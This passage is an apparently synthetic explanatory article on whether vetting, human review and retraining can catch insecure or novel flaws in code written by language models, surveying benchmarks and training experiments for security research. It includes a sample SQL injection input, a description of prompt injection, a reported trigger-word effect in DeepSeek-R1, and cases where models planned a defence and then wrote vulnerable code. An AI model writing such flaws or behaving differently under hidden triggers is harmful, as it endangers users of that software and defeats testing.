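# Novel insecure code from language models: can human review and retraining catch errors no reviewer has seen before?

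## What is insecure code, and what would make an error new?

Insecure code is program code that an attacker can exploit to harm the people who run it or depend on it. It often works correctly in normal use, so ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Language models, which learn to generate text and code from large amounts of existing text and code, now write a large share of new software, and some of what they write is insecure. One proposed remedy is to train models on code that someone has checked, have people review what the models write, and use the reviewers' corrections in further training. This clearly could work for mistakes that reviewers recognise. How much it would help with mistakes that no reviewer has seen before is much less clear, and depends partly on what counts as a new mistake.

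### One flaw, up close

Take a shop's website that lets customers search their own past orders. The orders sit in a database, and the site requests them in SQL, the standard language for database queries. A programmer can build the request in two ways:

```
Pasted in:
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + user + "' AND item = '" + text + "'"

With placeholders:
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ? AND item = ?"   (user and text sent separately)
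```

If a customer called Ana types `lamp`, both versions return her lamp orders. If she types `lamp' OR 'a'='a`, they behave very differently. In the pasted-in version, her quotation mark closes the item name early, and the rest of her text becomes part of the command:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'ana' AND item = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and Ana gets everybody's orders. In the version with placeholders, the database receives the command and the typed text separately, so it looks for an item with that exact text as its name and finds nothing.

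This is SQL injection. The example simplifies one in *CWE-89*, a reference page from MITRE, the US nonprofit that catalogues such flaws. Another input on the same page deletes the table's contents. MITRE points out that stripping out quotation marks is a flawed fix because some are legitimate, as in the name O'Reilly. Placeholders work better, though a programmer can undo their benefit by pasting text together elsewhere in the same query.

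### Vulnerabilities, weakness types and the lists of them

The shop's search page has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a particular program that an attacker can use. SQL injection is a weakness type, a kind of flaw that can occur in many programs. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. Weaknesses and vulnerabilities have separate numbering systems, which are easy to confuse. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that a CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw in one product. SQL injection is CWE-89, and each product with that flaw can have its own CVE number.

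The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is MITRE's public catalogue of weakness types. Version 5.0 came out on October 28, 2026 with 956 weaknesses, 16 of them new, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Entries vary in generality. CWE-89, which covers SQL injection, has a broader parent for all data queries and a narrower child for SQL injection through Hibernate, a database library for Java. The top level includes entries as broad as "Incorrect Calculation".

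Web developers are more likely to know the OWASP Top 10, a short list from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project. According to the security firm NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), the list began in 2003 as an awareness document about the most prevalent problems in web applications and is now in its eighth edition. Injection still ranks fifth in the 2025 edition, down from third in 2021, although its standard fix is well known. CPO Magazine reports that the list's researchers attribute the drop partly to better design habits.

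### What a static analyser can report

A static analyser, such as Semgrep, CodeQL or Bandit, searches source code for known flaw patterns without running the program. GitHub's *The architecture of SAST tools* (2024) describes the steps, using SQL injection as its example. The analyser first splits the code into tokens, the words and symbols of the programming language. It then builds a more abstract representation of how the tokens fit together and works out what they refer to. Finally, it performs taint analysis, in which it marks data from outside the program as untrusted, follows that data from one variable to the next, and raises an alert if the data reaches a database command without being cleaned.

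The early steps reduce false alarms. *Static Analysis for Security* (Chess and McGraw, 2004) gives the example of `gets`, a dangerous input function in C. A plain text search for the name also finds a comment warning programmers never to use it and a harmless variable, `begetsNextChild`.

But someone has to specify which data is untrusted, which destinations are dangerous, and what counts as cleaning the data. In Semgrep, whoever writes the rule does this. Chess and McGraw pointed out more than twenty years ago that a tool will never find a problem if nobody has written a rule for it. Similarly, they wrote that people must know what vulnerabilities look like before they can examine code rigorously.

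Engineers often write the rule after someone discovers the vulnerability. Microsoft (2018) described how its security engineers worked out the root cause of a vulnerability, wrote queries to find similar code elsewhere, and kept those queries to run again. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* calls this variant analysis and calls the known vulnerability the "seed".

An analyser can still check code its makers have never seen. A rule about untrusted text reaching a database command works on a program written this morning. Many more rules could also be written. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (2023) presents a study of 1,323 defects that human reviewers had found in code. For each defect, the researchers formulated the rule it broke and asked what sort of tool might check that rule. Tools could in principle detect as many as 76% of the defects, far more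 than existing tools had been shown to detect. Because people had already noticed every defect in the study, the figure measures how much of reviewers' knowledge could become rules and doesn't cover flaws outside that knowledge.

An analyser can miss even a well-understood flaw that it has a rule for. MITRE warns that analysers may miss SQL injection when a program reaches its database through a custom function or an outside library, especially if the analyser cannot access the library's code.

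### How a code model is made

Training usually starts with pretraining. The developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of code and prose, and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes one such collection, The Stack, whose first version held six terabytes of source files in 358 programming languages. Much of the code in these collections comes from public repositories such as GitHub, which contain code with known vulnerabilities and mostly do not enforce secure coding practices. The training data will therefore include queries with input pasted in as well as queries that use placeholders.

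Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data. OpenAI made Codex, an early code model, by fine-tuning a version of its general-purpose model GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts. A person, another model or a set of automatic tests scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score measures only whether the program works, the shop's code, which pastes user input into a query, gets full marks unless the test writer thought to include a quotation mark in the input.

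Vetting happens before pretraining or fine-tuning, when developers discard code in which a tool or a person has found a flaw. The remaining code is called vetted code, and it may still contain flaws that nobody found. Human review happens after the model has written code, when a person reads or tests it before accepting it. Feedback training then uses the judgements of reviewers or tools to change the model's weights, either by fine-tuning on corrected examples or by turning the judgements into scores for reinforcement learning.

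### Three senses of "new"

In the mildest sense, an error is new when a known flaw appears in new code. Suppose a model writes a booking system for a dentist and pastes the patient's name into an SQL query. Nobody has seen that particular vulnerability before, because the program did not exist, but anyone who knows SQL injection can spot it, and so can an analyser with the right rule.

A new form is a known weakness type reached by an unfamiliar route. In several of the real SQL injection cases that MITRE lists, the attacker's text arrived by a familiar route, in a user name or password. In another, it arrived in the fields of a digital certificate, which a security product then displayed on its dashboard, and in another it arrived in a message to an AI chatbot. The fix is the same in each case, but a reviewer who thinks of SQL injection as a problem with web forms may never look at the certificate,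 and an analyser will not follow data from a certificate unless its rules treat certificates as untrusted. An unfamiliar combination of known weaknesses is also a new form. MITRE uses "chain" for a sequence in which one weakness makes another possible, as when a miscalculated size leads a program to write past the end of its memory. A reviewer who knows both weaknesses could still miss the connection between them.

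A flaw belongs to a new class if it fits no catalogued type. SQL injection was once a new class. The earliest reference in MITRE's entry for it is a December 1998 article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, by a writer using the name rain.forest.puppy. A reviewer who had never heard of the attack could have read the shop's query carefully and seen only normal code.

A more recent candidate is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page. MITRE (2024) listed it as CWE-1427 that November. It is arguably a new form of an old problem, since it works like SQL injection by getting data treated as instructions. But it could also be called new, and with better reason, because the fix for SQL injection does not carry over. A database can keep the command separate from the customer's text. Ji and colleagues observe that a model that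 reads outside pages may be unable to tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

So the border between a new form and a new class depends on how broad a type one is willing to accept, and nearly anything fits under a heading like "Incorrect Calculation". Nor does a new number in the catalogue prove that a flaw is new. One of the 2026 additions, CWE-1461, concerns hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the finished circuit. MITRE describes the work behind it as filling a gap in coverage, which is a different thing from discovering a flaw. (MITRE also uses "class" for one of its levels of generality. Here a "new class" means only a flaw without a fitting entry.)

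The phrase "no reviewer has seen it" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no reviewer anywhere has seen the error, as with SQL injection before somebody first worked it out. Or it can mean that specialists elsewhere know the error well, but none of the reviewers whose judgements are used to train the model has seen it. In that case, the model's pretraining data may even include a description of the flaw, although nobody has ever marked an example of it in the model's own code. A company could deal with the second case by hiring those specialists or buying their rules, but in the first case no such specialists exist.

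### The remedy as a loop

In November 2024, Ji and colleagues covered part of this problem in the CSET report. They divided the risks into three: models that write insecure code, models that attackers can manipulate, and later effects such as insecure output entering the training data of future models. The first was already well documented, and in their own test, which used prompts chosen to provoke bugs, almost half of the snippets from five models contained them. They discussed novelty only briefly, writing that if AI tools tend to make different mistakes from human programmers, "new classes of vulnerabilities may emerge or become commonplace". But they also wrote that developers have always written insecure code, and that existing ways of managing that risk could work for AI-written code too.

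The report advised AI developers to remove known vulnerable code from training data, test models for security as well as function, and keep watching for unforeseen insecure output. Removing known vulnerable code can only address flaws that somebody has already identified. The report did not explain how to recognise unforeseen flaws, and its list of measures did not include retraining models on any that developers found.

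With retraining added, the remedy becomes a loop of four steps. An unseen error has a way out of each:

1. **Vetting.** Developers filter the training code with analysers and human readers. If there is no rule for a flaw and no reader recognises it, the code that contains it stays in the training set as clean.
2. **Generating.** The model writes new code. It may reproduce a flaw that vetting missed, or it may put sound pieces together in an unsound way, so that the flaw was never in the training data for anyone to remove.
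3. **Reviewing.** People and tools check the output. A reviewer who does not recognise the flaw accepts the code.
4. **Retraining.** The developer changes the model's weights according to the verdicts. A flaw without a verdict against it gets no correction of its own, so any improvement would have to spill over from corrections of other flaws.

The third step can do more harm than a single missed flaw. Once a reviewer accepts the code, the approval may become training data, and the next round of training then rewards the model for the flaw. Some accepted code also ends up in public repositories. From there it can enter a later model's pretraining data, where the same analysers, with the same rules, may pass it again.

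## What flaws do current models write, and are any of them new?

Tests of current models find insecure code in from about a quarter of tasks to about four-fifths of working solutions. The results vary this much because researchers set very different tasks and score them in different ways. Almost all the flaws reported belong to known weakness types, but most of these tests can only detect flaws that somebody described beforehand, so they provide limited evidence that models write nothing new.

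### Features that programmers once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a demanding benchmark that starts from real mistakes. It tests coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and test their own work over many steps. "Vibe coding" is slang for describing a program in plain language and accepting the result with little review.

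The team started with more than 20,000 fixes for vulnerabilities in open-source software and built 186 tasks from them, covering 79 weakness types. For each task, they took the project as it stood just before the fix and had a model delete the code for the affected feature. A model then wrote a request describing what the feature should do, without mentioning security. The agent being tested had to write the feature again within the project. The projects averaged 236,000 lines.

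The team graded the result with two sets of tests. Feature tests checked that the feature worked, and security tests, taken from the change that had fixed the vulnerability, checked whether the flaw was back. The team accepted a task only if the old vulnerable version passed the feature tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

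Zhao and colleagues tested four models in each of three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model act on files and run programs. Claude 4 Sonnet in a framework called SWE-agent produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but that code was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were vulnerable. The highest rate of code that was both working and secure was 12.9%, for Gemini 3 Pro in the same framework.

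One of the failures was in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a password against the stored record. Django's own version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that the check always takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case. It gave the right answer and would pass a functional test, but an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist.

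Models that were better at programming did not necessarily write more secure code. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved far fewer tasks overall than Claude 4 Sonnet, but on the tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

These figures show that agents often repeat mistakes that people made and then fixed in public. They do not show that agents are worse than people. Every task exists because a programmer first wrote that feature insecurely, so the original human code would score zero on security. The figures also do not measure the rate of flaws in ordinary work, since the team chose features that are easy to get wrong.

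Older benchmarks covered fewer types of weakness. BaxBench, from 2025, tests models on writing the server side of web applications and runs expert-designed attacks against the results. It covers 13 weakness types by Zhao and colleagues' count.

### Newer agents on similar tasks

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects and calls the results the Agent Security League. The top entry in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* is the code editor Cursor running GPT-5.5. It produced working code for 84.9% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 24.0%, which means about 72% of the working solutions were vulnerable. The newest entry dates from May 30, 2026, so the list predates several of the strongest current models.

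Endor Labs has published different scores for the same combinations of agent and model. *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records*, a post on the company's blog (Haynes, 2026), gave Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 91.1% for working code and 22.9% for secure code. The League table lists the same combination, with the same date, at 79.9% and 18.4%. Codex with GPT-5.4 has 17.3% for security in the post and 21.8% in the table. Haynes put the uncertainty in any result at two to three percentage points or more, and these gaps are larger. They are big enough to reorder the leaders, so the ranking is less reliable than the broad finding that most working solutions are insecure.

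Haynes attributes that finding to training. Tests give model developers plenty of signals about whether code works, but vulnerable code that works produces no error, so there is much less to learn from. But Haynes thought the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 might mean that Anthropic had begun training for security, which would be a reason to expect further gains.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study in which Ilya Kabanov tested four models from 2026 on SusVibes and on CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions. The models solved 83% to 95% of tasks, but only 24% to 36% of answers were both correct and free of the flaw that the task was meant to expose.

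Kabanov also tried some remedies that do not involve training:

- Telling the model to follow good security practice added between 1 and 8 percentage points on the tasks set in whole projects.
- Asking it to reason harder did not improve security, and halved the number of working solutions.
- Making it write a threat model first, meaning a list of what an attacker might try, brought the share of secure and working answers to between 43% and 49%.
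- Adding a security review by the model afterwards brought it to between 47% and 56%, at four to five times the computing cost of generating code alone.

The last two results are substantial. They suggest that much of the problem comes from models not using what they already know, which matters for whether the flaws are new.

### Small functions and four kinds of flaw

Veracode, which sells a code scanner, gets much higher security scores from a much easier test. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weakness types. In each task, a model completes a single function from a comment. The prompts do not mention security, and each function can be written safely or unsafely. Veracode's own static analyser decides whether the code contains the relevant flaw.

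The four types are SQL injection, weak cryptography (such as an outdated method of scrambling data), cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a website puts a visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, and other visitors' browsers run any code it contains. In log injection, a program writes an attacker's text to its log, the file where it records events, and the text can add false entries.

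Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gave an average pass rate of 56% in July, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest at 68%. By the October update, the average had risen to 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score at 73% (Veracode, 2026). Veracode called this the first meaningful gain since 2025.

The rates by weakness type tell a less cheerful story. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a blog post that checks the October figures, set them against July's. With the spring figures added, they look like this:

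| Share of tasks without the flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Simple average of the four | 49% | 49% | 50.4% |
| Veracode's overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The last two rows should be close. Vonk noticed the gap in October and suggested that Veracode might weight the types differently or use more tasks for some than for others. Unequal task counts cannot explain the spring gap, because each type then had twenty tasks. The breakdowns may cover a different set of models from the headline rate. In any case, the four rates together rose by about one point between July and October, while the headline rate rose by six.

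Some of the six points may also come from a change in which models were tested. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, and as Vonk points out, adding stronger models raises the average even if no model improves. The record also rose by only one point in a year if measured from the 72% that Veracode (2025) had announced for GPT-5 Mini the previous November, rather than from the 68% that Veracode gave as the previous high.

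The pass rates for each type of flaw are more informative than the average. A programmer can avoid SQL injection through one habit, using placeholders, and a model can learn that habit from examples. Vonk thinks the pass rate for cross-site scripting has risen slightly for a similar reason, since modern web frameworks neutralise text by default and newer training code uses them. Log injection has no such standard fix. Whoever writes the code has to follow a visitor's text through several functions to the log, and the pass rate has stayed near 12%.

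Pass rates also vary by programming language. In the spring test, Java code passed only 29% of the time, compared with 57% to 62% for the other three languages. Veracode hypothesizes that models learned Java from public code that predates modern security practice, which is plausible but untested.

A pass in this test means only that Veracode's scanner found no flaw of the expected type in one short function. The company doesn't check whether the function does its job, and a different scanner might be stricter or more lenient about what counts as cleaning the text. Like Endor Labs, Veracode profits when customers conclude that AI-written code needs checking. That is a reason to prefer the detailed rates to the headline, but not to discard the results. Zhao and colleagues, who work mainly at universities, found a worse problem on harder tasks.

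### Are models worse than programmers?

None of these tests has a fair human comparison. Two large studies from 2026 do, and they disagree.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took human-written Python, Java and C functions from more than 34,000 open-source projects. They gave each function's docstring, the short description programmers write alongside the code, to three families of model: OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. This produced 787,562 pairs, each containing a human-written and a generated function for the same task. The generated functions had about half the length and half the branching of the human ones.

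They then ran Semgrep over both sets and sorted its findings by CWE number and severity. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones. The reverse was true in C, where programmers manage memory by hand. The human C functions had more high-severity memory flaws than the generated ones.

Since those models are no longer the newest, Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8. Its code had security findings on about a third of 600 tasks, mostly injection flaws and flaws in handling several operations at once. The team had built the benchmark from the most error-prone functions in the study, so a third is not the model's normal rate, but the result shows that a much stronger model still writes these flaws.

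Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked instead at code that developers had kept. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment referred to. They compared this code with human code of similar length from the same project and in the same language, written before the project's first known use of AI. CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

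Most of that overall difference has little to do with security. The two most common types of alert, CWE-563 and CWE-561, concern values that a program never uses and code that it never runs. They make up 51.0% of the alerts in human code and 44.6% of those in AI code. Without them, the totals fall to roughly 6.6 alerts per thousand lines for human code and 5.6 for AI code, and the gap shrinks from about 3.5 to about one.

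The disagreement is sharpest when the results are split by language. Improta and colleagues found that models did worse than people on severe flaws in Python and Java but better in C. Mao and colleagues found the opposite in these languages, the only three both studies cover, with more high-risk alerts in human code for Python and Java and more in AI code for C.

There are several possible reasons. Improta and colleagues examined raw output that a model wrote from a short description, without seeing the rest of the project. Mao and colleagues examined code that a developer had chosen to keep and may have edited. Developers who credit an AI tool in a comment may also be more careful than those who don't. The studies also used different models, and analysers whose rules cover different things. Some of the labels are wrong too. Mao and colleagues checked 100 of the functions by hand and found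 that 87 were AI-generated.

Improta and colleagues' study is the better guide to what models produce, and Mao and colleagues' to what ends up in shared software. If developers' editing explains much of the difference between the two studies' results, that would be encouraging for human review, at least for flaws that developers recognise. But Mao and colleagues saw only the finished code, so they can't tell how much developers changed or whether those changes removed any vulnerabilities. The two studies do rule out the claim that models write more dangerous code than people in every setting.

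### Old flaws in new code

Models constantly write errors that are new in the weakest sense, which is that a known flaw appears in newly written code. Each of Veracode's failed functions is an example. The errors in SusVibes are often barely new even in this sense, because the agent puts back a flaw that a programmer had already fixed in the same feature of the same project.

Models don't seem to write insecure code mainly because they lack information. According to Lagonsin, the models in Kabanov's study reproduced vulnerabilities that were publicly documented before their training. In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model named the exact defence it needed in its planning notes, then wrote the vulnerable version. A model that writes "compare these in constant time" in its plan and then doesn't do it has made an ordinary mistake, which a reviewer could catch by reading both the plan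 and the code.

Zhao and colleagues found much the same when they gave the agent hints. When they told Claude 4 Sonnet which weakness type each task involved, its score for working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. In another experiment, they gave it the full list of types and asked it to choose the relevant ones. Usually only one type was right, but it chose about seven per task and still often missed the right one. Its score for working and secure code rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57.0% to 50.0%, partly because some solutions that had been both correct and secure stopped working.

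Most of the flaws that researchers have measured are of a kind that specialists can already recognise, so there is plenty for review and retraining to correct before unseen errors become the problem. It also means that describing a flaw to a model doesn't reliably stop the model from writing it.

### Familiar flaws by unfamiliar routes

There is good evidence that models make a different mix of mistakes from people, but less evidence that they produce new forms, where a known type of weakness appears by an unexpected route. Mao and colleagues found that, after unused code, AI code had relatively more error-handling problems, and that log injection was among its most common alerts. Human code had relatively more timing flaws, unreleased resources and leaks of internal information. Improta and colleagues found that models' defects tended to be simple and repetitive, such as parameters that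 a function never uses.

A different mix of flaws could still lead reviewers to miss some. Improta and colleagues argue that programmers developed their reviewing habits and tools on human code, and that these may now be aimed at the wrong flaws. Their example is a model calling a library that does not exist, which attackers can exploit by creating that library. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test any reviewers, and every flaw in the mix above fits a category in the CWE catalogue.

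Vonk describes a more subtle case from his own website, which he builds with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The site's search page uses the safe method to insert text everywhere except in one spot where, according to a comment in the code, the search library has already neutralised the text. That may well be true, in which case there is no vulnerability, but the page's safety now depends on how somebody else's library behaves, including after its next update. The possible flaw is ordinary cross-site scripting, but it would come from an assumption that looks like careful documentation. Vonk notes that none of Veracode's tests would catch it.

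SusVibes would probably miss many such cases too. Its security tests, an average of 3.5 per task, check for the flaw that the original programmer made. An agent that avoids that flaw but introduces a different one can pass as secure. The published rates therefore cover only particular flaws in particular places, and the true share of solutions with some vulnerability could be higher. The scores also don't show how many of the extra flaws, if any, take an unfamiliar form.

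### Why these studies could not find a new class

All three studies would miss a flaw that fits no catalogued type. In the study by Improta and colleagues, Semgrep has no rule for such a flaw and raises no alert, so the function counts as clean. In Veracode's test, the function passes because the scanner checks only for one of four types. SusVibes records the solution as secure because the old flaw is absent.

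This method can't show whether models write new kinds of flaws, because researchers search only for flaws on a list of known ones. If a model replaced every SQL injection with a flaw nobody had described, it would get a perfect score for SQL injection, and the test would miss the new flaw.

Sorting the results can also hide new kinds of flaw. Improta and colleagues map each finding to a CWE number so that they can compare languages and authors, which is sensible. But even if an analyser did detect an unusual flaw, it would probably end up under one of the catalogue's broad headings, alongside many ordinary flaws.

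The circularity also makes good results harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues found a lower alert rate for AI code, which could mean that the code is safer or that more of its flaws fall outside CodeQL's rules. They have no evidence for the second explanation, and careful use by developers could explain the lower rate without it, but counting alerts doesn't show which explanation is right.

These studies are good evidence that models write many known flaws, and fair evidence of the proportions. They provide almost no evidence on whether models also write flaws outside the catalogue, but they were not designed to discover new classes.

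To find a new class of flaw, a study would have to start from failures and then derive its categories from them. Improta and colleagues describe one such study, in which Tambon and colleagues read faulty functions written by models and grouped them by what had gone wrong. Some groups were mistakes that human programmers also make, such as misreading the task or forgetting an unusual case. Another was the hallucinated object, where the code uses something that does not exist, and a list of typical human errors might well have left it out. But the study covered faults in general, and most faults give an attacker nothing to use, so a new kind of fault is easier to find than a new kind of attack.

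New catalogue entries could also provide evidence if they came from flaws that people first noticed in generated code. MITRE's 2024 entry for prompt injection doesn't qualify, because it concerns programs that contain a language model, and a person could have written every line of such a program.

No study described here shows a model writing a new class of flaw. This is weak evidence that models don't write such flaws, since many people now read and attack AI-written code and might have found one. The benchmarks add little to that evidence, because their results would look the same whether or not models wrote them.

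### The dispute over DeepSeek's trigger words

CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, wrote less secure code when the prompt contained politically sensitive words. A developer would have no reason to expect such words to affect a program's security.

Someone who tried to replicate the result reported on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, that the model's code was very often insecure even without the sensitive words. This high baseline makes the effect hard to confirm or refute. If 90 programs in 100 are already vulnerable, a trigger word can make at most ten more vulnerable, and random variation could easily hide a smaller change. The baseline might reflect harder tasks or stricter marking, in which case CrowdStrike's effect could still be real under its own conditions. It might also mean that the original comparison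 depended heavily on how CrowdStrike chose and judged the tasks. Until someone repeats the test with tasks that the model usually gets right, the effect remains possible but unconfirmed.

Even if CrowdStrike is right, the trigger is new but the flaw itself may be ordinary. A reviewer who knows SQL injection can spot it in the finished code without knowing which word in the prompt made it more likely. But people who test models before release would miss the problem, because the model would get its normal score on a benchmark with neutral prompts, such as Veracode's, and the testers would have no reason to try the words that change it.

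## Can a model trained only on vetted code still write insecure code?

In every experiment so far, models trained on vetted code have still written insecure code. Removing flawed code from the training data makes models write fewer flaws, but many remain, and in the largest experiment security flaws fell less than most other faults. All the experiments started from a model that had already learned from unfiltered code, so none tested a model trained only on vetted code.

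A model trained only on vetted code can still write insecure code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, identifies pretraining data as the root of their insecurity and recommends finding and removing code with known vulnerabilities. This would prevent flaws that models copy from that code, but models also make mistakes that were rare in their training data and combine sound pieces of code in unsound ways.

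### Retraining without the flagged functions

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test. The team took 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, each with a short description, and checked them with 686 Semgrep rules, 582 of which concern security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98%, and found syntax errors in another 37,253. About a fifth of the flagged functions had a security problem. Most of the rest had milder faults, such as opening a file without stating its text encoding.

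The team then fine-tuned two copies of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model. They trained one copy on all the functions and the other on the 4,156,154 left after removing the flagged and broken ones. Each copy wrote the same 551,641 functions from their descriptions, and the team checked the results with Semgrep.

Of the functions written by the model trained on everything, Semgrep flagged 5.85%. For the model trained on cleaned code, the figure was 2.16%. Cleaning cost almost nothing in ability, since the two models solved 51% and 50% of a standard set of 164 programming problems. In one example, both had to turn a vehicle's listing number into a hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. The model trained on everything used MD5, an outdated method that Semgrep flags, while the other used SHA-256, which Semgrep recommends. (It is debatable whether MD5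 does any harm here, since a listing number is hardly a secret.)

The result for security alone is weaker. Improta and colleagues give the total number of issues and the share in each category, and multiplying the two gives approximate counts:

| Issues in the generated functions | Trained on everything | Trained on cleaned code | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 73,251 | 22,466 | 69% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
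| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Security | 5,030 | 2,760 | 45% |
| Correctness | 1,880 | 1,280 | 32% |

Cleaning the training set removed more than two-thirds of all issues from the model's output but less than half of the security issues. Semgrep's rules flagged nothing in the cleaned training set, yet they still flagged about one security issue for every 200 functions written by the model trained on it.

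Some of these may come from the base model. DeepSeek-Coder was pretrained on two trillion tokens of code and text, which Improta and colleagues could neither inspect nor clean. By the same arithmetic, the model wrote about 5,150 security issues before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on uncleaned code barely changed that number, and fine-tuning on cleaned code nearly halved it. A possible explanation is that the model learned insecure habits in pretraining and the cleaner examples only partly overrode them. But the comparison is rough, because the base model also wrote twice as many functions with syntax errors, and nobody can confirm the explanation without the pretraining data.

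The other main caveat is that the team used Semgrep both to decide which code was "clean" and to measure the improvement. A flaw without a Semgrep rule stayed in both training sets and was not counted in either set of results. The team checked 400 of Semgrep's alerts by hand and found that 97.75% were correct, so false alarms are not a serious worry. That check can't reveal flaws that Semgrep missed, though. The team also kept only short functions, which excludes any flaw that depends on how several functions work together.

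### Mistakes that were rare in the training code

Two of the most common faults in the generated code were rare in the model's training code. In one, the model left out the parentheses that make Python run a function. For example, `self.is_ready` refers to a check without running it, as `self.is_ready()` would. In the other, the model wrote an `if` statement whose two branches did the same thing, so the condition had no effect. Improta and colleagues say that people rarely make either mistake.

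Both count as maintainability issues, which made up about 20% of the issues in the training code and 65% of those in the output. Very roughly, there was one maintainability issue for every 70 training functions and one for every 12 generated functions. Even the model trained on cleaned code wrote one for every 40 functions, a higher rate than in the uncleaned training code.

The model was therefore not just copying mistakes at the rate it had seen them. But the training examples did matter, since missing parentheses were also the most common maintainability issue in the training code, and removing the flagged functions cut this category by 71%. The model seems to have learned an uncommon mistake and then made it far more often than programmers do. Filtering can help with a mistake like that, but the number of bad examples does not reliably predict how often the model will make it.

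Neither fault is a security flaw in itself, but a missing pair of parentheses could cause one. Python treats a reference to a function as true, so if a programmer writes `if user.is_admin:` instead of `if user.is_admin():`, every user passes the check. This example is hypothetical, not from the study, but it shows how a harmless-looking slip could open a program to attack even if the training data contained no insecure examples.

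### Two smaller experiments

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, made a similar comparison on a much smaller scale. They ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions, and it flagged 6,965, about 6%. They fine-tuned one copy of CodeT5, an older code model, on all the functions and another on only the ones Bandit hadn't flagged. They gave both models five prompts for tasks that programmers often get wrong, such as running a command or looking up a user in a database.

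Most of the output was unusable. When the prompt asked for a function to encrypt text, both models repeated the same checks on the input dozens of times and never encrypted anything. On three of the five prompts, neither model wrote anything coherent enough to judge for security. On a fourth, both wrote nearly the same safe code for reading a file.

The whole difference between the models therefore comes from one prompt, the database lookup. The model trained on everything pasted the username into an SQL query, while the model trained on filtered code correctly used placeholders. Xia and Alalfi rated the second model's code secure, but it repeated the condition `username = ?` many times, so the query could not run as written. Even with the repair they propose, the function would return "true" whenever the query ran without an error, whether or not it found the user.

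A single difference in five prompts could easily be chance. Xia and Alalfi submitted each prompt three times, but the models gave identical answers each time, so the repeats added no information. They rightly describe their evidence as weak. It is consistent with the larger study but adds very little to it.

Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, got usable code and a clearer gain in security. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a general-purpose open model, on generated programs that a separate model had judged free of vulnerabilities. They tested it on 54 unfinished programs, each chosen because it is easy to complete with a particular flaw. After fine-tuning, the model completed 37% of them insecurely (20 programs), down from 57% (31). When they fine-tuned the same model on ordinary, unscreened code instead, it completed 59% insecurely.

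The improvement looks smaller on less familiar tasks. Mou and colleagues generated the training programs with the same method they used to extend their own test set. On CyberSecEval, the older benchmark of short snippets, the secure share rose only from 23% to 26%, and the model trained on unscreened code did slightly better, at 29%. The same judging model screened the training programs and graded the results on the 54 tasks. It agreed with human experts about 78% of the time on a sample of those tasks, so it probably accepted some insecure programs for training.

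### What a vetted collection still contains

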